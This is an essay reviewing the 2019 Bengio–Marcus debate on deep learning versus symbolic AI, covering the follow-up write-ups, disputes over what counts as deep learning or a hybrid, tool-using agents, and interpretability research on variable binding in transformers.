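# Who won the 2019 Bengio–Marcus AI debate: the write-ups that followed

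## The debate and the published exchange after it

On 23 December 2019 Yoshua Bengio and Gary Marcus debated "the best way forward for AI" at Mila, a machine-learning institute in Montreal. Bengio, Mila's founder and a professor at the Université de Montréal, is a pioneer of deep learning, the technique behind most of the advances in AI since about 2012. He shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun. Marcus is a cognitive scientist and professor emeritus at New York University who had argued for about thirty years that deep learning and its forerunners could not by themselves capture the human mind. He had also founded a machine-learning company, Geometric Intelligence, which Uber bought in 2016, and was running another, Robust.AI, by the time of the debate.

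Hamilton, Nayak and colleagues (2022) sum up the disagreement with a line from each man in *Is Neuro-Symbolic AI Meeting its Promise in Natural Language Processing?* Marcus thought that "expecting a monolithic architecture to handle abstraction and reasoning is unrealistic". Bengio thought that "sequential reasoning can be performed while staying in a deep learning framework". Marcus therefore wanted a hybrid system that joins neural networks to the older methods of symbolic AI, while Bengio wanted to extend neural networks until they could reason.

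### Neural networks and symbolic AI

A neural network is a program made of simple units in layers, loosely modelled on nerve cells. Each unit takes numbers from the layer below, multiplies each one by a weight, adds up the products and sends a result to the layer above. Training sets the weights automatically. For each example, a program compares the network's output with the right answer, works out how much each weight contributed to the error, and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error. Programmers call this procedure backpropagation. Deep learning is machine learning with networks of many layers, though what else the term covers became a separate dispute after the debate.

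In symbolic AI, or "good old-fashioned AI" (GOFAI), a programmer writes explicit rules that apply to explicit symbols. Marcus (2018), in *Deep Learning*, illustrated such rules with the equation f = ma, which gives the force for any mass and acceleration, including values that nobody has tried. A line of code such as "if x is greater than y, do a" is just as general. Symbolic AI is weak at learning. The best-known attempt to write down common sense in logical form, Doug Lenat's CYC project, began in 1984 and took thousands of person-years, and even Marcus admits that most researchers who have heard of it consider it a failure.

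Neural networks learn well, but mostly within their training distribution, the range of cases from which their examples come. *The Next Decade in AI* (Marcus, 2020) illustrates the difficulty with a toy problem. A simple layered network is trained to repeat binary numbers, using the examples 0010, 1000, 1010 and 0100. It will then usually copy 1110 and 0110 correctly, although it has never met them. Given 1111, however, it typically answers 1110, because all four training examples end in 0 and the network has learned that the last digit is 0. A person would have seen the rule "repeat the number" and applied it to every digit.

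In Marcus's 1998 experiments, neither adding layers nor enlarging them fixed the fault. He acknowledged that an engineer could fix this particular case in many ways, and that success depends heavily on how the problem is encoded. The example shows a real failure in one old, simple kind of network, but it does not establish that every network must fail in the same way.

Bengio accepted the general point. In April 2019, eight months before the debate, he and Marcus spoke on successive days at a conference in Montreal. Synced's *Bengio and Marcus at World AI Summit in Montréal* (2019) quotes Bengio as telling the audience that models "cheat" when they rely on superficial statistical regularities, and that they stay vulnerable to cases outside the training distribution. He attributed humans' better generalisation to a more accurate internal model of causes. The two men already agreed on the main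 problem but differed over how to solve it.

### From Twitter to Montreal

The public quarrel began in January 2018, when Marcus's *Deep Learning* set out the limits of the technique and proposed joining it to symbolic systems. Han (2018), in *Gary Marcus' Deep Learning Critique Triggers Backlash*, covered the reaction and expected more Twitter debates that year. TNW's *World renowned AI experts duke it out on Twitter* reported on a larger one in November. Bengio had told *Technology Review* that he wanted to build on deep learning and extend it to reasoning, causality and exploration of the world. Marcus, who had listed similar gaps in 2012, tweeted the interview with approval. According to his Nautilus essay *Why Robot Brains Need Symbols* (2018), he expected a few retweets. LeCun replied that Marcus hated deep learning and had no right to criticise it because he did not develop algorithms.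 Marcus rejected both charges. The quarrel continued through 2019. *A Smoldering Conflict Flares*, an article in the AI newsletter The Batch, recounts the argument that followed when OpenAI's robot hand solved a Rubik's Cube that October. Marcus pointed out that a conventional algorithm had computed the moves, and others answered that the robot could have learned them with more training. Marcus described LeCun as his main opponent and Bengio as the deep-learning pioneer with whom he agreed.

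That may explain the modest purpose of the Montreal event. According to the announcement, Pressenza's *Yoshua Bengio and Gary Marcus on the best way forward for AI*, both men believed the field might benefit if they set out where they agreed and disagreed. Vincent Boucher of Montreal.AI, the organiser, moderated. The announced start was 7 pm, but the organiser moved it forward by half an hour. The debate ran for two hours. Each man gave a short presentation, then they talked with each other and took audience questions.

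Bengio and Marcus had both set reading in advance, which the organiser's page, *The Best Way Forward For AI*, still lists. Bengio's list included a talk he had given twelve days before the debate on taking deep learning from "System 1" to "System 2", psychologists' terms for fast, intuitive thinking and slow, deliberate thinking. Marcus's included his 1999 study of rule learning in seven-month-old infants and two chapters of his book *The Algebraic Mind* (2001), which MIT Press made free for the occasion.

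The event's title did not specify the question being debated, and later accounts described it differently. Synced's *The Debate of the Next Decade* (2020) reported that Marcus, opening a second debate in the series a year later, said he and Bengio had discussed whether big data and deep learning alone were enough to reach artificial general intelligence. On that wording, Bengio had partly conceded the point before the debate, because he had been saying since 2018 that deep learning needed extending. A viewer's blog post, gigasquid's *Thoughts on AI Debate 2* (2020), described his position more favorably, saying he had argued that deep learning could reach general AI "through its own paradigm". Both descriptions can be true if the extensions Bengio had in mind still count as deep learning. Marcus doubted that those extensions would be enough without symbols.

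### The write-ups

The debate continued in print the next day. *The Best Way Forward For AI* gives the sequence:

- 24 December 2019: Tiernan Ray, *Devil's in the details in Historic AI debate*, on the technology news site ZDNet.
- 26 December: Gary Marcus, *Bengio-Marcus AI Debate Post Mortem, Part I: The Deep Learning Pivot*.
- 26 December: Yoshua Bengio, *Response to Gary Marcus*.
- 27 December: Gary Marcus, *A research program is not a set of techniques*.
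- 27 December: Yoshua Bengio, *Yoshua's definition of Deep Learning*.
- 28 December: Tiernan Ray, *What's in a name? The "deep learning" debate*, again on ZDNet.
- 1 January 2020: Gary Marcus, *Deep learning, science, engineering, research, and terminology*.
- 14 February 2020: Gary Marcus, *The Next Decade in AI* (the paper itself bears the date 17 February).

To judge by the titles, the meaning of the words "deep learning" had become a subject in its own right within four days.

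Unlike the holiday exchange, Marcus's February paper lays out a research programme over more than fifty pages. The programme has four parts: hybrid architectures, large stores of partly abstract knowledge, methods of reasoning, and internal models of the world that a system updates as events unfold. Marcus returns to the debate only occasionally, and these passages suggest that relations had warmed but the central technical disagreement remained. He sees "a long-overdue thaw" between the deep-learning field and the people who work with symbols, and cites a remark of Bengio's from the debate as a sign of it. A few pages later he quotes Bengio's bet, from their exchange afterwards, that variants of deep learning can achieve something like symbolic computation on a very different foundation from GOFAI.

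### What observers made of it

Early reports stressed agreement. In *Yoshua Bengio and Gary Marcus debate AI*, a two-sentence summary published on AIhub on 7 January, Smith (2020) wrote that the two had found common ground on hybrid systems but had differed over terminology and the histories of the various methods. Smith uses "hybrid" to mean deep learning in tandem with any other AI method, whereas Marcus meant, more narrowly, a neural network combined with symbol manipulation. A person could therefore accept Smith's kind of hybrid and still reject Marcus's.

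The Batch found the conversation "remarkably civil". According to *A Smoldering Conflict Flares*, both men acknowledged that symbolists, who think rules are crucial to cognition, and connectionists, who trust large networks of simple units, needed to collaborate. The newsletter was not neutral, since it comes from DeepLearning.AI, the company of Andrew Ng, whose predictions Marcus had criticised by name in his Nautilus essay. It also describes Marcus as waging a tireless campaign "to knock deep learning off its pedestal", which makes its report of civility more believable. The division into two opposed camps fits Marcus less well, because he had written in 2018 that he did not want to abandon deep learning and that symbols "won't cut it on their own".

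Researchers who already worked on hybrids were more enthusiastic. In *Neurosymbolic AI*, d'Avila Garcez and Lamb (2020) discussed the debate alongside a conversation at the AAAI conference in early 2020 between Bengio, Hinton, LeCun and the psychologist Daniel Kahneman. They saw "a clear convergence" there towards integrating symbolic reasoning with deep learning, and they took Kahneman's remarks as support for Marcus's view that deliberate thought manipulates symbols. They come closer than any other observer here to siding with Marcus. They also had a stake in the outcome, since both had spent years on this kind of integration. Marcus's paper calls their earlier work foundational, and a Brazilian newspaper had run the headline, in Portuguese, that the AI debate of the year cited Lamb's work.

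Two surveys from 2022 describe the same convergence more cautiously. *Towards Data-and Knowledge-Driven Artificial Intelligence* finds that the participants in the two events agreed "in broad strokes" that future systems should handle abstract concepts and reason soundly. Hardly anyone in AI would have objected to those goals, and the participants still disagreed about how to represent symbols in a deep network and how to combine the two traditions.

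Hamilton and colleagues say that the debate prompted "passionate exchanges" and helped to spur a dramatic increase in research on hybrids, which they measured as a share of all computer science articles. But they also attribute the increase to the success of deep learning, which had exposed its own limits, and a count of articles cannot separate the two causes. Even if the debate did lead people into hybrid research, the popularity of Marcus's subject would not show that he was right.

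### Three ways to win

A debater can win by persuading the audience, by drawing a concession from the opponent, or by turning out to be right years later. People who argued over this debate often did not distinguish between these kinds of winning, and the evidence for each is very different.

There is almost no evidence of who the audience thought won. The organiser's page lists slides, readings, replies and press coverage, but no vote or judges. The closest thing to a vote was at an unofficial viewing party on the streaming site Twitch, hosted by a member of the forum of Numenta, a company that studies the brain in order to build AI. Viewers could award points for delivery, technical content, science and rebuttal. The host's thread, *Let's Watch the Marcus / Bengio AI Debate*, contains the rules but no final score. A score would have meant little anyway, because followers of the host's channel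 had 100 points to give while other viewers had 10, and the people watching were already interested in one particular theory of the brain.

Comments in the same thread have the same limits. One member, who read the set texts before the debate, had already sided partly with each man. He or she agreed with Marcus that existing networks were impoverished, but thought "he does not think big enough", because a properly arranged network could do the job without his symbols. A few remarks from enthusiasts who chose to post do not show what the audience in Montreal or on the worldwide livestream thought.

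Concessions are easier to trace because both men wrote so much down, but an admission counts as a concession only if the speaker had not made it before. Bengio had called for extending deep learning to reasoning and causality more than a year before the debate. Marcus had described deep learning as important and useful since 2012, so his praise for it in Montreal would not have been new either. Marcus's case that Bengio had changed his position covers a longer period. His Nautilus essay contrasts the 2018 interview with a 2015 article in *Nature* in which LeCun, Bengio and Hinton called for new paradigms to "replace the rule-based manipulation of symbolic expressions". The contrast is real, but Bengio could want machines that reason and still want to replace symbolic rules, and Marcus himself hedged by calling it a change "in view, or at least framing".

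Being right in the long run matters most for the subject, but it is the hardest kind of win to claim. Marcus wrote in February 2020 that waiting for reasoning and internal models to emerge from ever larger training sets was "like waiting for a miracle". He also predicted that any robust system would contain some mechanism for variable binding, which means attaching a value to a variable, such as setting x to 3. Bengio predicted that networks could get comparable results by other means.

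The abilities of later systems provide a fairly direct test of the forecast about larger training sets. Performance alone cannot settle the bet about mechanisms because, as Marcus allowed, researchers might look inside a successful network and find that it manipulates symbols. He said he would count that as a victory for both neural networks and symbols.

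## What counts as deep learning and what counts as a hybrid

The title of Marcus's 27 December reply to Bengio, *A research program is not a set of techniques*, names two things that "deep learning" could mean. If it means a particular set of techniques, Bengio's newer proposals fall outside deep learning, and Marcus can claim a concession. Bengio conceded nothing if it means an open research programme, because the same proposals continue that programme.

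### A set of techniques or a research programme

The argument that Bengio has made a concession rests on two premises. The first is a narrow definition of deep learning as the training of many-layered networks by backpropagation on large numbers of examples. The second is that Bengio now wants more than this. Marcus cites two of Bengio's proposals from 2019, one for a system that would work out causes from the way its data shift when circumstances change, and one for a network that would learn how to divide its work among modules. In *Yoshua Bengio wants neural nets that reason*, Bengio writes that "simply scaling up is not going to fill the gap" between machines and people. He wants to build into models an ability to discover high-level concepts and reason with them. If both premises hold, Bengio agrees with Marcus that deep learning is not enough.

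The narrow definition is the weak premise, because techniques change in any field. d'Avila Garcez and Lamb point out that the original paper on deep learning proposed stacks of restricted Boltzmann machines, a type of small network, and that attention turned only later to convolutional networks, which are best known for recognising images. If the term covered only what that first paper proposed, convolutional networks would not count as deep learning. Marcus does not stick to the narrow definition either. In his February 2020 paper, he describes Bengio's proposals as "significantly broadening the toolkit of deep learning", which treats them as part of the field, and objects only that they will not suffice. Even under the narrow definition, Bengio would have conceded only that existing networks fall short, as he had said before the debate, and not that they need symbols.

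The opposite argument defines deep learning broadly, as a research programme held together by a commitment rather than by its tools. Bengio's proposals keep that commitment, so by this definition they are deep learning. The argument then depends on what the commitment is. Marcus gave one answer in March 2020, during a debate with Danny Lange, who ran AI at the software company Unity. MIT Technology Review's *A debate between AI experts shows a battle over the technology’s future* (2020) quotes him as saying that, according to Bengio, "the only commitment of deep learning was that it be neurologically based". This is an opponent's account of Bengio's view, given in a single spoken sentence three months after his debate with Bengio. Marcus brought it up to show that deep-learning researchers contradicted one another, since Lange had just compared imitating the brain to building a mechanical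 horse.

Taken literally, a definition of deep learning based on neural inspiration excludes too little. Marcus believes that human brains manipulate symbols. If he is right, a network that manipulated symbols would be as true to the brain as one that did not, and the definition would cover his programme as well as Bengio's. Supporters of deep learning could then apply the term to whatever worked, so their forecast that it will succeed could hardly fail. More technical definitions can also be too broad. D'Avila Garcez and Lamb object that LeCun's does not even separate deep networks from shallow ones.

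A definition of deep learning can allow new techniques and still exclude some systems. *Deep Learning for AI*, the Turing Award lecture by Bengio, LeCun and Hinton, describes a move "From Hand-Coded Symbolic Expressions to Learned Distributed Representations". A distributed representation stores a concept as a pattern of numbers across many units, whereas a symbolic program gives each concept its own label. Lange made a similar distinction when he said that he and Marcus disagreed about whether engineers supply a system's intelligence or the system learns it. By that standard, Bengio's modules and causal learners are still deep learning, because networks would learn them from data, but a database that people fill in by hand is not. The standard also makes the forecast testable, because the forecast would be wrong if networks continued to need hand-written components for things that people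 can do.

This middle definition seems the fairest to both men, because under it Marcus can't claim that Bengio abandoned deep learning, and Bengio's side can't claim every future success for deep learning in advance.

### Two meanings of "hybrid"

The word "hybrid" causes the same kind of trouble, as two 2022 essays in the magazine *Noema* show. In *What AI Can Tell Us About Intelligence*, Browning and LeCun use it for a model with a "non-differentiable symbolic manipulator", a module that engineers design and install. Backpropagation needs differentiable functions, meaning that a slight change in a weight produces a slight, calculable change in the output. A rule that either applies or does not apply has no slope for backpropagation to follow, so training cannot adjust it in the usual way.

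Marcus replied in *Deep Learning Alone Isn’t Getting Us To Human-Like AI* that any system using both symbols and neural networks is a hybrid, however it came to be one, and wrote that "a learned hybrid is still a hybrid". He argued that how a system develops is a separate question from how it computes once it has developed.

If a network trained only on examples developed its own machinery for handling variables, Browning and LeCun would call that a success for deep learning without a hybrid, and Marcus would call it a hybrid. Both sides could claim to have been right while agreeing on every fact. The important disagreement is whether engineers must build symbol manipulation in or whether a network can learn it. Browning and LeCun call this the main debate, and dismiss as "semantics" the question of whether the code that implements a network makes it a hybrid. Marcus accepts that learning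 is possible in principle, but he judged it unlikely in 2001 and thought in 2022 that networks still did not manage it reliably.

Several of the about twenty projects that Marcus listed as promising hybrids in his February 2020 paper also fit comfortably within deep learning, so the boundary is blurred. In a Logic Tensor Network, for example, a programmer writes a logical statement, and the system translates it into a formula that gives a degree of truth between 0 and 1. When the network's answers violate the statement, the formula adds a penalty to the error that training tries to reduce, and training then adjusts the weights as usual. A deep-learning researcher could call this a normal network with an unusual training objective. D'Avila Garcez and Lamb still class it as a hybrid because the logic remains a separate module, which a user can use to question the trained network.

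Google Search is a better example for Marcus's case. It uses the Knowledge Graph, an explicit database, to determine whether "Paris" means the French capital, the town in Texas or Paris Hilton, and a neural network called BERT for tasks such as finding synonyms. Describing the training objective differently would not make that database a neural network. Marcus knew of no detailed public account, though, of how much each part contributes.

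The computer scientist Henry Kautz proposed a more orderly scheme in 2020, with six types of neurosymbolic system. D'Avila Garcez and Lamb describe Type 1 as standard deep learning whose inputs and outputs happen to be symbols, as in translation, and acknowledge that some may find this "a stretch". If Type 1 counts, every language model has been neurosymbolic from the start, and the label excludes as little as "neurologically based" did. Type 6 would perform true symbolic reasoning inside a neural engine, and no complete example existed when they wrote. Bengio's bet on symbolic-like computation inside a network comes close to Type 6. If it succeeded, Kautz's scheme could classify the result as a hybrid, the kind of system Marcus argued for.

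### AlphaGo and the Rubik's cube

AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go-playing program, combines neural networks with Monte Carlo tree search. The search builds a tree of possible moves and replies, and uses the networks' estimates of how promising each position is to choose which branches to explore further. Marcus counts the tree as symbolic and notes that the networks alone play less well. Kautz classifies AlphaGo as Type 2, in which a neural core is loosely coupled to a symbolic problem solver.

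AlphaGo's search is not deep learning under the narrow or middle definition, because programmers wrote it and it has no weights to train. Whether it counts under the broad definition is unclear, since one could argue that looking ahead in a game imitates human thought. AlphaGo is therefore a hybrid in Marcus's sense, and also in Browning and LeCun's if the whole program is treated as the model.

AlphaGo's tree search supports Marcus's classification of the program as a hybrid more than it supports his larger case for building human knowledge into machines. Rich Sutton, a pioneer of learning by trial and error, argued in his essay *The Bitter Lesson* that general methods that exploit computing power beat methods that rely on human knowledge. Tree search is general in this sense because it has no built-in knowledge of good Go and can examine more positions with more computing time. DeepMind's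 later version learned without records of human games but kept the search, which fits Sutton's argument and Marcus's classification equally well.

OpenAI's 2019 robot hand had a clearer division of labour. A network learned by trial and error how to turn the cube's faces without dropping it, while Kociemba's algorithm, a conventional program, worked out which faces to turn. Marcus counted 13 uses of "neural" in OpenAI's paper and none of "hybrid" or "symbolic", and concluded that only a very careful reader would notice the symbolic part. His complaint is fair, because even the broad definition of deep learning excludes Kociemba's algorithm, which does not learn and is not modelled on neurons. But, as his critics replied, using a ready-made solver shows only that it was convenient, and a network might still have learned the moves.

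### Agents that write code and proofs

The systems of 2025 and 2026 are harder to classify because their neural networks write much of the symbolic material themselves. A language model is a neural network that produces text by predicting what comes next, and an agent runs such a model in a loop with other software. When the agent has to calculate something, the model writes a short Python program, an interpreter runs it, and the result goes back to the model. Similarly, Google DeepMind's AlphaProof writes mathematical proofs in a formal language, and a checker accepts a proof only if every step obeys the rules of logic. The interpreter and the checker are symbolic, and neither is deep learning under any of the three definitions.

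Marcus regards such systems as proof that he was right. In *How o3 and Grok 4 Accidentally Vindicated Neurosymbolic AI*, Marcus (2025) pointed to models from OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI that did better on hard tests when they could use such tools. He also cited an Apple study of the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of rings between pegs without putting a larger ring on a smaller one. Models that had to work without code failed at eight rings. Another group responded to Apple by letting models such as OpenAI's o3 write code, which greatly improved their performance. To support calling these systems neurosymbolic, Marcus quoted François Chollet, a machine-learning researcher, who wrote that AlphaGo and a language model with a code interpreter are both neurosymbolic by "universally accepted definitions".

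Marcus made larger claims in 2026. In April, his essay *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM* discussed Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. Its leaked source code included a 3,167-line file, largely a single if-then structure with 486 branch points, which he thought the founders of symbolic AI would have recognised at once. He called this a "massive vindication" and referred readers to his debate with Bengio. In a May post, Marcus (2026) counted 53 symbolic tools and half a million lines of symbolic code, and claimed "complete vindication for everything I have said since 2001". In another post, he claimed more modestly that he had always said deep learning would need supplementing and was now watching it happen.

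Some readers disputed the conclusion of the 2025 essay *o3 and Grok 4 accidentally vindicate neurosymbolic AI*. In an online discussion, an anonymous commenter wrote that the essay "looks like a surrender" and argued that if giving a language model Python counts as a win for Marcus's paradigm, the big AI companies have been winning since 2022. Another compared the tools to bicycles, useful for a language model to ride. On this view, the achievement belongs to the network that learned to use them. A third asked who was supposed to have surrendered, since Marcus's complaint was that the leaders of the field had long dismissed the need for such tools.

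That last reply works well against Geoffrey Hinton, who said in 2018 that recent progress had come from "sucking in data, not from people putting programs inside". It works less well against Bengio, whose bet was about what a network could do on its own foundation. Engineers who attach an interpreter to a network show that the interpreter is useful, but they don't settle that bet. Marcus does write in his *Noema* essay that Bengio "explicitly denied the need for symbol manipulation" in the debate, though this is again an account by Bengio's opponent.

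The Tower of Hanoi supports both sides. Eight rings take at least 255 moves, so a model that writes out every move has many chances to make a mistake. A model that writes a correct program has produced a rule that works for any number of rings, which is the kind of generality Marcus thought networks lacked. But it then needs a symbolic machine to run the program reliably, as he would have expected. People wrote the symbolic part of AlphaGo and the robot hand, whereas here the network writes the program and people supply only the language and the interpreter.

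Scientific American quotes Sutton as saying that the bitter lesson still applies and that adding "a symbolic, more manually crafted element is probably a mistake". He was speaking generally, and much of his objection doesn't apply to a Python interpreter, because it contains no hand-made knowledge of any particular problem. The objection applies more to Claude Code's 486 branches.

Marcus's boldest claim is that Claude Code is better because it is neurosymbolic, not because of scaling. The leaked file cannot establish that. Ordinary commercial software is full of if-then statements, and the number of lines does not measure how much they contribute. Testing the claim would require running the same model without its surrounding software, then the same software with a weaker model. The comparisons in his 2025 essay are of the first kind, and they show that tools help. Without the second kind,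 nobody can say how much of the improvement came from better networks.

The phrase "everything I have said since 2001" is also broader than Marcus's own assessment. In the April essay, he wrote that only the first of the four parts of his 2020 programme, the hybrid architecture, had been realised.

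## Symbol manipulation and attention

To judge Bengio's bet on what a network can do without outside tools, we need a precise definition of symbol manipulation and a way to look for it in the network's numbers.

Marcus builds symbol manipulation from variables, instances, bindings and operations. In y = x + 2, x and y are variables, and a number such as 3 is an instance. Setting x to 3 is a binding, and addition is an operation. The operation works for every number without any learning, as with f = ma.

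Marcus counts as a symbol any code that another part of the system uses, such as an output unit that stands for a word, and he thinks all current systems have symbols in this weak sense. The dispute is therefore mostly about bindings and operations, both of which he considers essential to human thought. In his 1999 study, seven-month-old infants recognised the ABB pattern of "la ta ta" in strings made entirely of new syllables.

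### Why the copying network fails

Marcus's copying network, which returns 1110 for 1111, has no general operation of this kind. In the 1998 experiments, he trained it on the five-digit binary forms of the even numbers from 0 to 30 and tested it on the odd numbers from 1 to 31.

The network failed because of how backpropagation updates weights. It changes each weight in proportion to the signal entering it, and the last input was 0 in every training example, so the weights leading out of that input never changed. Training also pushed the last output towards 0, which was always the right answer. When the last input is finally 1, the signal passes through weights that still have their random starting values. The network therefore has to learn each position separately.

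Mitchell, Minervini and colleagues (2018), in *Extrapolation in NLP*, repeated the test with a single-layer network. Its mean squared error was below 0.00001 on the even numbers and 0.99 on the odd ones. They then found four changes that almost eliminated the error:

- They represented the digit 1 by the number 0 and the digit 0 by the number 1, so that the last input was always active in training. They call this a "cheap hack".
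- They constrained the weights so that everything in the input had to reappear in the output.
- They converted each binary number into a single ordinary quantity, which avoids the difficulty altogether.
- They used a convolutional network, which slides one small set of weights along the digits, so that whatever it learns about the first four also applies to the fifth.

The convolutional network supports Marcus's argument about as much as it weakens it. It passed his test, but only because its designers had built in the assumption that every position works the same way. It applies the same weights at each position, which is close to what he calls an operation over a variable, where the variable is "the digit in this position".

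Some researchers think the test is unfair. *Generalisation in Neural Networks Does not Require Feature Overlap* (2021) points out that a network's inputs and outputs are separate spaces, and that the data need not show which output corresponds to which input. People find the task easy because the correspondence is obvious to them. This is a good reason not to call the network's answer illogical, but people who rely on a system will still expect it to continue a pattern as they would.

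Later work showed that generalization depends heavily on how inputs are encoded. According to *Which Learning Algorithms Can Generalize Identity-Based Rules to Novel Inputs?* (2016), feed-forward networks, in which signals travel only from input to output, cannot extend identity-based rules to new inputs under certain conditions, however many hidden layers they have. *Generalizing Outside the Training Set* (2020) found that a network failed when each letter had its own input unit, but partly succeeded when letters were represented by overlapping patterns of numbers.

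Li and Webb (2026) report the most striking newer result in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* Their networks saw one example of an ABA or ABB pattern and then had to complete a second example of the same pattern. Given "cat dog dog pen cup", the answer is "cup". In one version, some words appeared only as A during training and others only as B, and the test reversed these roles. This resembles asking Marcus's network to copy a 1 in a position where it has only seen 0. With a vocabulary of 100 words, a plain multilayer network did worse as more of the words had fixed roles. With 10,000 words, it was perfect even when all the words had fixed roles.

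The old type of network can pass a similar test. But the one that did had five million training examples, compared with sixteen for Marcus's network, and its encoding gave each word the same vector of numbers in every position. Marcus was right that extra layers would not fix his network, though not every network of that type fails this kind of test.

### Attention as approximate lookup

Transformers, the networks behind today's language models, have a component called attention that looks more like variable binding. Bengio co-wrote one of the early papers on attention in 2014. He and colleagues describe it as a way for a network to choose its inputs as it runs.

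Each stored item has two vectors, a key and a value. The part of the network that needs information produces a third vector, the query. The calculation then has three steps:

1. Multiply the query and each key number by number and add up the products. The result, written q·k, is a score that is higher for a better match.
2. Apply the softmax function, which raises the constant e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides by the total. The resulting weights are positive and add up to 1.
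3. Multiply each value by its weight and add up the results.

Suppose that three items have scores of 4, 0 and 0 and that their values are the single numbers 10, 20 and 30.

| Score | e to the power of the score | Weight | Value | Weight × value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 54.60 | 0.965 | 10 | 9.65 |
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.018 | 20 | 0.35 |
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.018 | 30 | 0.53 |
| Total | 56.60 | 1 (rounded) | | 10.53 |

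A conventional program that looked up the matching item would return exactly 10. Attention returns 10.53 because it also gives a little weight to the other two values. Raising the matching score to 8 would bring the output to 10.01. But if a thousand other items had scores of 0, a matching score of 4 would get only about 5% of the weight. Attention is therefore close to exact lookup only when training has made the right match far outweigh all the other items combined.

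In attention, a key paired with a value works much like a variable bound to an instance, and the network makes new pairs for every input without changing its weights. Attention therefore has something like Marcus's bindings and an operation for retrieving them. The arithmetic does not guarantee variables, however, because a key may represent a particular word rather than an abstract role such as "the subject of the sentence". Keys represent roles only if the network learns this in training.

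The leakage is less of a problem because a language model ends each step by choosing one word from a fixed list. This removes small errors, just as rounding 10.53 to the nearest stored value gives 10. Errors can still build up over many layers before that choice. Blending can also be useful when the right match is uncertain, whereas exact lookup has to pick one item. Attention is best described as approximate lookup, which a network can use for variable binding or for something else.

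### The thaw and the bet

Marcus took Bengio's discussion in Montreal of techniques for passing variables by name as evidence of a thaw between the two camps. Normally, when a program calls a procedure with a variable x whose value is 3, it passes the 3. Passing by name passes x itself, and the procedure looks up its value when needed. Some early programming languages worked this way, so Marcus understood Bengio, a deep-learning pioneer, to be proposing to borrow a standard symbolic technique.

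Bengio's written bet is more guarded, covering only the "symbolic-like computation which humans may actually perform", on "a substrate very different from GOFAI". He thought such a system would share human limits, such as handling only a few levels of recursion (structures nested inside structures of the same kind). He also thought it would learn, cope with uncertainty and avoid the long searches that slow down symbolic reasoning.

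Bengio and Marcus agreed about much of what a system should be able to do, but not about whether engineers should use symbolic machinery to achieve it. In their 2021 lecture, Bengio and his co-authors credit symbolic AI with aiming to manipulate "abstract variables, types, and instances", and say they want neural networks to do the same with vectors. This is more favorable to symbolic AI's goals than the 2015 call to replace symbolic rules.

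They also differed on how reliably AI should reason. Marcus accepts that memory limits people's symbol manipulation, but he sees no reason for AI to copy human weaknesses, just as there is no reason for computers to go without chips for fast arithmetic. A network that reasoned with human-like lapses would win Bengio's bet but would not be reliable enough for Marcus.

Using a different substrate does not by itself make a system an alternative to symbol manipulation. Gears and silicon can compute the same sum, and Marcus argues that a neural network might be manipulating symbols without its designers knowing. He therefore proposed examining what happens inside the network.

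### The mapping test

In Marcus's mapping test, researchers check whether the parts of a successful network correspond to variables, instances, bindings and operations, much as chemistry corresponds to physics. Neural networks and symbols both win only if the parts "map perfectly onto symbol-manipulation", and symbol manipulation loses if none of them do.

Those conditions don't cover results between "perfectly" and "none". They also depend on what "correspond" means, and Marcus's examples allow a generous reading. He suggests that a system that stores each experience in a separate memory, then retrieves the memories and computes over them, might already have recognisable variables and bindings.

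Researchers have since developed a formal version of the test, known as causal abstraction. As *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) defines it, they write down an algorithm the network might be using and a map from the network's internal states to the algorithm's. Then they run the network on two inputs, copy part of its internal activity from one run into the other, and check whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. For example, if the copied part holds x = 3, a run in which x was 5 should now continue as though x were 3.

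The result depends on the map. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) states that whether a network implements an algorithm is always relative to a chosen alignment between them. Some translation is necessary. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) gives an example in which a trained network's raw weights reveal nothing about its algorithm without a learned translation. But if the map can be any function, the test is worthless, because the map can compute the value of x from the network's record of the input and make it look as if the network had stored that value. Almost any network that retained its input would then pass.

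*Parasite Features* (2026) contrasts a strict definition, in which an identifiable set of neurons must act as the variable for every pair of inputs, with looser ones that allow the network to encode the variable in a hidden form. Marcus did not say which he meant. His test can fail only if researchers restrict in advance how the network may be mapped to the variable, then check the mapping's predictions by intervening in the network.

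### Looking inside transformers

In *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025) trained a small transformer with 37.8 million weights on 450,000 short programs. Each program had 16 assignments, such as k = 2, j = k and w = j, followed by a request for the value of one variable. Finding the value took up to four steps, and some assignments were distractors. The network eventually solved more than 99.9% of new programs.

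At first the model guessed numbers and was right about 12% of the time. It then reached 56% by favouring numbers on a program's first two lines, where the answers often were. It later learned the general method of following the chain of assignments. Wu and colleagues located separate groups of components for numbers and for variable names, and swapped each group between programs. The swaps had the predicted effect 92.17% of the time for numbers and 87.08% for names.

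This is good evidence of variables and bindings in a network whose designers built in neither. The network is less consistent than an ordinary interpreter, which treats every line the same way. After training, it still used its old shortcut for answers on the first line and followed the chain only when the shortcut would fail. The training programs were also symbolic, so the experiment shows what a transformer can learn, but not what it will learn from ordinary text.

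In *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025) studied Meta's language model Llama3-70B, which nobody had trained for the task. They gave it two examples of an ABA or ABB pattern made of random words and asked it to complete a third, which it did correctly 95% of the time. The task closely resembles the one Marcus gave to infants.

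Yang and colleagues identified three groups of attention heads, the units that perform attention within a layer. Heads in the early layers convert words into codes for their roles, A or B. Heads in the middle layers predict which role comes next, and heads in the later layers retrieve the word that fills it. To separate roles from words, they compared prompts in which the same word played different roles. Copying activity between these prompts changed the model's answers as predicted. When they disabled the most important heads in any one group, the probability of the right answer soon fell to zero, whereas they had to disable nearly all of the control heads to get the same result.

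These codes still carried traces of the particular words, so the variables were not fully abstract. Yang and colleagues conclude that their findings conflict with the claim, which they attribute to Marcus, that networks need innate symbol-processing machinery. They also see support for the older claim that abstract thought needs symbol processing, whether innate or learned.

Li and Webb then asked what makes such mechanisms appear. They calculated the average difference in a network's internal activity between ABA and ABB examples, added it to the network's activity, and counted how often the answer switched to the one the other rule would give. Transformers trained with a vocabulary of 100 words and two rules solved new problems but switched only 5% of the time. With ten rules, they switched 95% of the time. A network can therefore get the right answers and still fail this test. Training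 the two-rule networks for much longer also sharply increased how often they switched.

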